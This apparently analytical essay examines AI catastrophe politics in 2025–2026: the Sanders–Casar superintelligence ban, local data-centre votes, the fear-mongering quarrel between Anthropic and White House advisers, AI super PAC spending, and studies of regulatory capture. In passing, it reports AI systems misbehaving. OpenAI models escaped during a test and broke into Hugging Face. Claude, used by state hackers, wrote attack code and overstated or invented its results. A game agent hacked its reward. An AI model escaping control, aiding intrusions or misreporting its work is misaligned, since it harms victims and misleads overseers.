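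The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so it goes further than the 2025 statement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the threshold in the bill's text is a majority of domains or tasks. The other part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which is close to what MIRI fears.

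Work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, the same figure as in Anthropic's June proposal, would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and developers would then need a federal charter. This is a weak way to end a pause, because a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it early by hiring quickly and writing lax rules.

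*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains the bill's strictest part, which would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. These warning signs include the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. According to the sponsors' own press release, today's models have both abilities, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading developers' current products. Both reckless and deliberate violations would be crimes, with prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases.

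The sponsors could reply that this is intentional, because they think current models are already out of control. Governments also ban some work on pathogens before anyone has been hurt. The bill does well on relevance but badly on proportion, because its ban on possession could, if read literally, cover a hospital that uses a model to look for security holes in its own network.

Casar seems to have noticed the difficulty. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and hoped that some Republicans would support it. The bill would address the danger that Anthropic described in June while leaving most uses of AI alone. It would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement, which Reason notes the September bill lacks. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified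 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Banning all such help would stop ordinary programming at every leading company, but a ban on only fully automatic research might never apply, because a company could keep one person in the process.

### From data centres to superintelligence

Sanders had proposed a broader bill in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, backed it in the House.

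The bill opens with ten findings about "catastrophic consequences". Only one gives a probability of extinction, Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Six describe predictions that workers will be replaced or plans to replace them. One is about the electricity that a Meta data centre in Louisiana will use. The findings also give the net worth of Musk, Jeff Bezos and three other billionaires, which doesn't affect whether their predictions are right.

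The moratorium is relevant to extinction because it would restrict new sites large enough for major training runs. It would cover sites above 20 megawatts with equipment for dense AI chips, and any other site that trained or ran AI at scale. Twenty megawatts can power about 14,000 H100 chips, which at 40% of their top speed would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three weeks. But developers could keep training in their existing data centres, one of which, Colossus 2, could perform that many operations in a few hours.

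The conditions for ending the moratorium are harder to defend as protection against catastrophe. Congress would have to pass laws meeting eight conditions, and only the first, federal approval of AI products before release, deals with dangerous systems. The others would prevent job losses, share the companies' wealth, protect household electricity bills and the climate, give communities a veto, end subsidies and guarantee union jobs. The moratorium would continue even if Congress solved the safety problem completely but did nothing about wages on building sites. Other countries would also need comparable laws before they could buy American chips for AI, so Japan could lose its supply because of its labour rules.

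Even the safety condition has a gap, because a law that checked only finished products would not have caught OpenAI's models, which escaped in July during a test before any release. The September bill covers development and internal use. It also drops the demands on wages, electricity bills and subsidies, and its summary does not mention jobs or data centres. Sanders had a better argument by September because of the accidents, and he wrote a bill that fitted it much more closely.

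Conservatives still suspected Sanders's motive. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) called AI a "convenient excuse" for a socialist to demand more government control. The accusation is partly true, because Sanders's presidential campaign proposed in 2019 that every company with more than $100 million in revenue should need a federal charter. The September bill reuses the charter idea, but its ban on superintelligence, the most drastic part, is much newer.

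### Is concentrated power part of the danger?

Sanders treats corporate power as part of the debate over AI catastrophe. When he announced the September bill, he objected to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding humanity's future.

One argument for this view is that an AI company's owners will accept risks that the public would refuse. Suppose a company believes that its next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making its owners very rich. The expected loss is 80 million lives, and almost all of the people at risk own no shares. The owners would die too, so they have some reason to be careful, but only they would get rich.

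Another argument is that a few people could use AI to take power. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will obey, but someone with an army of autonomous drones might not need soldiers. Sanders and Casar include overthrowing the US government in their definition of superintelligence. Amodei also warned in his June essay of a "surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". He was writing mainly about what governments might do.

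Both arguments support public control over dangerous systems. They give less support to redistributing wealth, and Sanders's other AI bill shows how redistribution can conflict with control. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes his June 2026 plan to give the public half of the largest AI companies. The public could use its shares to vote for caution, but if the fund held $7 trillion, a pause that cut share prices by a tenth would cost it $700 billion, and every citizen expecting a dividend would have a reason to oppose the pause.

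A powerful new department could also be abused. Its secretary would decide which AI companies may operate, and would answer to a president who might have friends and enemies among them. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June showed why that matters. A statute with published rules and access to the courts would reduce the danger, and Sanders is at least asking Congress for one.

### Why voters rejected data centres

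Local opposition to data centres can look like a popular movement against AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments. Five of the 41 measures were complete bans and twelve were partial bans.

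Opponents gave mostly local reasons. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid, but not extinction. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban in June. According to E&E News' *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, the measure's stated aims were to protect air, drinking water and public health and to keep rates down. Those aims did not mention extinction either. About 86% of the votes in the early count were in favour.

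The measures also make little sense as protection against extinction. Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. If a developer moves to the next county, Sunbury avoids the noise and water use, but the same model still gets built. That doesn't help anyone who fears losing control of AI, so the voters' stated reasons explain the ban much better.

This evidence covers campaigns, and individual voters may have had worries that no ballot measure lists. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts about data centres, which went from mostly positive to significantly negative between 2024 and 2026. Republicans were more negative than Democrats, and complained about costs, land, water and a lack of jobs.

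Amodei wrote in June that he saw hostility to data centres "as largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". One reason to believe him is that a data centre is the only part of the AI industry that most towns can vote on. But he gave no evidence, and his company needs data centres. The Monterey Park campaign began with a plan for one particular site, and residents can object to generators next door without being worried about the economy.

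Companies could test his view by paying for any rise in electricity rates, as he thinks they should and as Anthropic has promised to do. If towns then welcome data centres, they were objecting to the bills. If they still refuse, either he is right about the deeper anxiety or water use and noise matter more than he thinks.

Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the same political realignment in the response to superintelligence. Politicians may be the main people linking opposition to data centres with concern about superintelligence. The March bill cited Hinton's odds of extinction to support a moratorium that many towns wanted for reasons unrelated to extinction.

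### Safety advocates and their allies

Safety advocates have their own reasons to seek such allies, because their numbers are small and legislators hear far more often from parents and unions. Three groups sponsored California's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on corporate power and incomes. The bill included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would not have made private companies' models less dangerous, though supporters could argue that it would let universities do safety research.

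The broadest alliance has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In mid-2025, child-safety groups, unions, state officials, Bannon and AI safety advocates all fought the ten-year moratorium on such laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator, abandoned a compromise partly because she feared it would expose children to exploitation, and the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Warnings about superintelligence alone would probably not have won that many votes.

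Such an alliance can block a bill more easily than it can write one, because its members only need to dislike the same text. But some measures serve several causes. Whistleblower protection, for example, helps both an engineer who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm and one who finds that a model hides its mistakes. Enforcing rules that protect children could also give inspectors training and legal powers that they later use on more dangerous systems.

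Some people in the safety movement think this is a mistake. They argue that lawmakers who are never told the actual worry will write laws that don't address it. Age checks on chatbots do nothing about a model that escapes from a laboratory. Even a general slowdown may achieve little if nobody uses the time to make AI controllable. Advocates who emphasise how powerful the technology is, without explaining why its owners might lose control, may also persuade governments to race to build it, as the Manhattan Project proposal suggests. Campaigners who exaggerate harms they know little about may not be trusted when they talk about harms they do understand.

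The critics add that the direct argument works better than cautious advocates expect. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, told a parliamentary committee in London that AI could kill everyone. Politicians did not dismiss the idea as absurd, even though this was four months before the extinction statement made it respectable. One hearing is weak evidence, but the warning about unsuitable laws is strong because it does not depend on how that hearing went.

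Allies can support each other's policies while keeping their arguments separate. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, the bill includes fines of at least $1 million a day and a duty to help Congress assess loss of human oversight and existential threats. A month later they introduced a separate bill to keep AI companions away from children. A legislator who cares only about children can support the second bill and reject the first, and neither bill depends on the evidence for the other.

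### What did the critics want first?

The critics do no better than the companies on independence. Casar told Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people against billionaires (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). He and Sanders would want most of their economic programme even if AI were perfectly safe. The March moratorium is the clearest case of appropriation, because its supporters used an extinction warning to make wages and electricity bills conditions of a safety law.

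The September ban is different because it would not raise wages or lower anyone's bills, and people inside the industry endorsed it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. Scholz's job depends on the work the bill would stop, so it is hard to accuse him of using the danger to pursue a grievance against AI companies.

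Consistency is easier for people who do not build AI, because most of the losses fall on others. Sanders does accept a loss, since construction unions have generally welcomed data centres and his moratorium would take work from their members until Congress met his conditions. The voters deserve the least criticism, because they gave local reasons for local rules and will themselves lose tax revenue. It would be wrong to count their 40 victories as votes about extinction.

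## Is the charge of fear-mongering fair, and who gains from it?

Opponents of AI regulation often accuse people who make catastrophe arguments of spreading fear for profit. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun did so in 2023, and a White House official made the same accusation against Anthropic in 2025.

### Clark, Sacks and Anthropic

The quarrel began with a speech by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. He argued that people who look closely at AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature", and said he was "deeply afraid".

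Clark's evidence was less alarming than his image of AI as a creature. In tests, Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and AI had begun to write useful parts of the software that trains its successors. Clark also recalled a 2016 experiment in which a program steering a boat in a video game kept circling and setting the boat on fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. The experiment illustrates well how a system can pursue the goal its designers wrote down and miss the one they intended. It is little evidence that the software is a creature, and Clark himself said his policy ideas did not depend on AI being self-aware.

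Those ideas were modest. He wanted AI companies to listen to unions and religious leaders, and he urged the public to make the companies publish data on jobs, children's safety and misaligned models. But his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" does help his critics.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, responded the day after Clark published the speech by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". But Anthropic cannot have caused most of the state bills, because OpenAI had counted 781 of them by March 2025, six months before Anthropic's best-known success, the passage of California's SB 53.

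Other people with a stake also took sides. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". Around the same time, Sacks gave his own warning of disaster, which also supported the policy he wanted. He told a conference in San Francisco that China was the only country able to "basically beat us in AI".

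The administration had other reasons to be annoyed. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* notes that Amodei had missed a White House dinner for technology executives, and that Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use Claude for domestic surveillance. Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the government had recently approved Claude for official use.

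Amodei replied on 21 October in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had supported the exemption for small companies in SB 53 and would have preferred a federal standard. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were customers. This answers only half of the charge, because start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic. Amodei also spent much of the statement on Anthropic's agreements with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract, and did not defend Clark's account of the danger. Both sides argued about Anthropic's interests and barely discussed the danger itself.

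### The cyberattack report

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched the targets' networks, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

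Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* reports that Democratic senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. LeCun told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. According to The Stack, a technology news site, LeCun also accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

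Security specialists made a narrower and better complaint. Reports of this kind normally list the attackers' web addresses, the digital fingerprints of their files and the tools they used, so that other organisations can search their own systems, but Anthropic gave none of these. The security firm Volexity had published such details in October about a group it suspected of using language models, so publishing them was possible. Readers had to take Anthropic's word for the attack and for how much of the work AI had done.

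LeCun's claim about motive does not fit the report well. Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic was admitting its own safeguards had failed. Anthropic proposed nothing about open-weight models, and mostly advised security teams to use AI for defence and share information about threats. A company that only wanted to show off its product would probably have left out Claude's invented passwords. But Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the attackers' accounts, and nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model. Supporters of limits on open-weight models could therefore cite the incident in their favour, whatever Anthropic intended.

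Doubts that AI could do such work have since weakened, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI said that another of its unreleased models posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, Kahn reports. Neither event confirms the details of Anthropic's account.

### How the warnings are supposed to pay

The simplest theory is that the warnings are advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that AI companies need enormous sums from investors, that investors and customers pay for powerful technology, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. He thinks the warnings therefore help to sell AI, "intentional or not", so his argument does not require anyone to be lying.

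The premise about customers is doubtful. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and when he studied more than seventy television advertisements for it, he found optimistic themes of empowerment and efficiency. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and fed the opposition to data centres, which he would have had little reason to do if the warnings were good advertising. Amodei replied that the cause was a "crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

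The marketing theory is more plausible when the audience is investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown days after it filed confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". A prospective shareholder might well take warnings about AI as a promise of enormous power. Any effect on investors would be hard to isolate, though, because Anthropic's revenue had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, at least partly because of strong demand for its coding tools.

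According to the distraction theory, public attention is limited, so talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, which benefits the companies responsible for them. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun made this argument in October 2023, naming worker exploitation and data theft as the real dangers. The theory depends on its claim about attention, which researchers have tested in survey experiments. The theory does not explain Clark's speech well, because the speech recommends spending less time on biological weapons and self-improving AI and more on the worries people already have, such as unemployment.

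Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the leading companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without a clearly sustainable business, face competition from cheap Chinese models and from one another, and are about to sell shares at valuations in the trillions. In Stoller's account, a panic lets them ask to write the rules for their own industry. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that once such rules had defeated smaller developers, businesses would have to rent their AI from a company like Anthropic.

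Stoller's premise about profits was already doubtful for Anthropic, which reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter, though adjusted figures leave out some costs. His premise about competition is sound. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both rivals have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models and would benefit if governments scrutinised such models more closely.

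The claim that AI companies stoke panic to win rules that keep out newcomers is weakened by the fact that they do not ask for the same rules. In July 2026 Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. If OpenAI wanted costly rules to keep out newcomers, the stricter version would have suited it better. Amodei has also been criticised for asking for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that he wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, which it called a "negligently risky bet" if his warnings were true. Anthropic has since asked for a power to block releases.

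### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects all of these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's best evidence about experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He reports that over half of them put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

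Company interests cannot easily explain those numbers. Still, a researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster thinks disaster unlikely. In the team's 2023 survey, the share giving at least 10% also ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded, and researchers who already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Alexander gives no separate figures for company employees, so the survey does not show whether worry is as common outside the companies as inside them. It does show that worry is common outside them, which is enough to refute the idea that the companies invented it.

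Alexander's individual examples are more mixed. Yoshua Bengio had no AI company to promote, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. People rarely risk that much for a view they do not hold. But people who join AI companies out of concern about AI are also likely to leave over it, so former employees are not a representative group. Paul Christiano, another example, had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI. After he left, he no longer depended on the companies' money, but he and Amodei had formed their views together.

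Alexander says LeCun, the best-known sceptic, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is a fair answer to people who dismiss Amodei because of his shares, but it has no bearing on whether LeCun is wrong.

Alexander's strongest point is the timing of the warnings. A transcript from October 2013 records Amodei debating the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, two years before OpenAI was founded. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried that companies would race and neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win. Altman also raised the risk early, writing on his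 blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Amodei wanted AI companies to coordinate nine years before his September 2026 essay, at a time when he had no lead to protect. This is better evidence that his view did not come from commercial interest than anything in the debate about the essay. An old and sincere belief could still have become useful to him later.

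Alexander's claim that the plots would not benefit the plotters is weaker, because people do carry out bad plans. The warnings have not won Anthropic official favour, since the administration has attacked the company repeatedly and restricted its models in June 2026. But that does not show that the warnings were not strategic, and Anthropic may yet get the rules it wants.

### Sincere people can still be poor rule-makers

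Alexander was answering people who think the warnings are fake. A month earlier, Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, had granted that the insiders believe what they say, but argued that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". During the quarrel with Sacks, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, had also judged that Clark and Amodei believed their warnings.

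Part of his case is that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear thinking, and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. This could explain why colleagues at one company agree, but it does not explain the 2024 survey well, since most academics at large AI conferences are unlikely to be Rationalists. Using the origin of the belief to decide whether the danger is real would also be an example of the genetic fallacy.

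Karpf's argument about power is much stronger. He thinks each leader has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company building superintelligence first, and will therefore drop any promise that gets in the way. Sincerity makes this problem worse, because an executive who believes that a rival's victory would be catastrophic has a reason to break a promise to slow down even when the expense might deter an executive who only wants money.

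Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander, makes a similar objection to him in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander wants to keep open an option in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this amounts to the same plan as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. Alexander could answer that the careful companies would use their lead to make AI safe, but outsiders would have to trust them to do so, and Karpf says they should not.

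Karpf is less convincing about what the insiders want. He claims they oppose government intervention and prefer to regulate themselves, or at least to reach agreements that governments then enforce. Yet in June Anthropic asked for an agency that could stop the company's releases. His objection still applies to the details, such as which violations would let the agency act, because Anthropic drafted them. He also distrusts the Trump administration too much to want it to regulate AI now, so he would slow the industry through local fights over data centres. Those fights give towns a good deal of influence over how much AI companies can build, but almost none over the safety of their AI.

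### Who gains if people ignore the warnings

Political and financial interests are also behind the charge of fear-mongering. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X by dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling the movement a "doomer cult" or linking it to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that oppose AI regulation. Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX".

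Johnston is on the safety side of this debate. He chose accounts that were already promoting the criticism, so his sample cannot show how much of the backlash the industry produced. Resignations that millions of people read about also provoke real disagreement. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry and that safety groups run well-funded campaigns of their own, but his evidence does show that the accusers are not neutral.

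Investors in AI start-ups gain when governments leave AI alone, because new companies can launch products sooner and with less legal work. Chip makers gain too, because slower development would reduce demand for their chips. Techdirt quotes a press report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which could make the two companies' lead permanent. Their fear is some evidence for the control theory, since rivals have a reason to study who would benefit from a rule, though they also have a reason to exaggerate that fear.

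Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose. LeCun worked for one, Meta, when he first warned of regulatory capture. TechCentral.ie reports that he left at the end of 2025 and still fiercely supports open models, so at least his later view does not depend on his old employer. Open models also have defenders with little money at stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study them more freely.

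People who have only made a forecast can also face accusations. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in 2026 that the Trump administration would eventually see an advantage in creating legal risk around Chinese open-weight models. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Sacks wondered whether Ball was "confessing to a regulatory capture strategy" and said that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Ball said he was making a prediction.

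### The campaign money

Both sides have paid to influence elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) described Leading the Future as a $100 million network.

The group has reported less money in its filings than in its announcements. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the election records. The larger figure may include pledges and groups that file elsewhere. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, almost all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen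 Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. In April the network claimed more than $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given millions to a group that opposes strict AI rules, which fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI warns of extinction to obtain such rules. The proposed single national rulebook would suit OpenAI, but mainly because its rules would be light.

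Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action. Amodei gave $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. According to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, the non-profit says it had raised $80 million by the end of June. It does not disclose its donors.

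Anthropic required Public First Action to spend the $20 million on educating the public about AI policy and none of it on elections. The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because the gift lets it spend more of its other donations on candidates. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC for Democrats in the second quarter of 2026. At a revenue rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns $20 million in less than three hours, so it could afford the gift whether it gave out of conviction or as an investment in favourable rules.

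Meta has its own committees. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an online tracker, counted $1.6 million of their spending by 6 March.

The biggest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, although almost twice as much of this money was spent for him as against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had endorsed its position.

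Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats over the whole campaign, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, whichever network had paid. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

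### What evidence of motive can show

A speaker's interests affect how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a professor with nothing to sell would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 15% of the time if it were not. The professor's warning should raise the 20% to 60%. An executive who profits from warnings might be just as likely to warn of a real danger, but also issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were not real. The executive's warning should raise the 20% only to about 27%.

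If a reader puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 20%, and an executive would issue the same warning whether or not it was, the warning should leave that estimate at 20%. A financial motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning evidence that AI is safe. The same reasoning applies to an investor who says there is nothing to worry about.

Proof of bad faith would have to come from what people say in private. American tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and their internal documents later showed that they knew better. The AI equivalent would be records of executives warning the public while telling colleagues that the risk was negligible. The known private record on Amodei instead suggests good faith, because Hedley's plan for a coalition of laboratories was an internal OpenAI presentation and Amodei gained nothing from it in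 public. Sacks's charge is therefore unfair to Amodei if it means that he does not believe his warnings. It is fairer as a criticism of Clark's imagery, which was more frightening than his evidence justified.

A company's motives matter when deciding who should have power. If a company has a strong reason to abandon its promises, someone else should write the rules and check compliance, even if everyone at the company is honest. Legislators can also ask interested parties for evidence that others can check. If Anthropic had published the hackers' web addresses and file fingerprints in November 2025, other organisations could have checked its account against activity on their own networks, and its motives for publishing it would have mattered much less.

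## What do studies find about the effect of catastrophe claims on policy?

A warning's sincerity does not determine its effect on policy. Researchers cannot rerun the negotiations over the EU's AI Act without the 2023 extinction statement, so they have studied the effect of such warnings indirectly. Some have interviewed people who watch lobbyists at work, or counted the arguments in news reports. Others have shown different warnings to thousands of people and measured their reactions.

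### Which arguments does the industry use?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They define regulatory capture as any case where industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. This includes weakening or blocking a good rule, whereas most people who accuse AI companies of capture have in mind strict rules that keep newcomers out. They also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because companies make them when it suits their interests.

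The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to too little regulation, leaving AI with no rules, weak rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals and neglect others. In 15 of the 17 interviews they described agenda-setting, in which companies spread arguments against regulation and steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over what officials learn about AI. In the published version, Wei and colleagues add that seven mentioned officials' deference to people of high status.

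Warning about extinction could be a way of setting the agenda. An executive who persuades a senator that rogue superintelligence is the main problem may draw the senator's attention away from problems such as biased hiring software. But the experts mainly described arguments against regulation, while the best-known warnings from executives in 2023 came with requests for licences and tests. The interviews also show only how many experts mentioned each mechanism, and even one they all mentioned may change few laws. All 17 experts came from outside the industry, so none gave the companies' side.

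A study of news reports had similar findings. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 articles about AI regulation. Members of their group had collected 25, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people checked each article for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, such as lobbying, bribery, ignoring existing laws and paying for research. The researchers recorded 249 instances.

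The readers also noted any argument used to justify such behaviour, and found at least one in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in the AI race, and then competitiveness, in 12. Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which is about extinction or loss of control.

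In this study, the companies and their allies relied on arguments that an airline or a bank would use against a regulator. The sample covers the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which the British government held to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, so reporters had plenty of talk of extinction to quote. Its absence suggests that it was not the industry's main tool. The nearest thing to a catastrophe claim was the AI race, which people used to argue for fewer rules.

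However, the readers may have missed some extinction talk. They were looking for arguments that justified capture, so they might not have counted a warning that only made an executive look responsible. They could also have put some warnings under "hyping technologies", one of the 27 mechanisms. Before discussing their choices, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and had none in common in 35. The results also depended on who chose the articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those the group collected and 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they cannot show whether any of the mechanisms changed a law, and their sample ends 18 months before the slowdown debate of September 2026.

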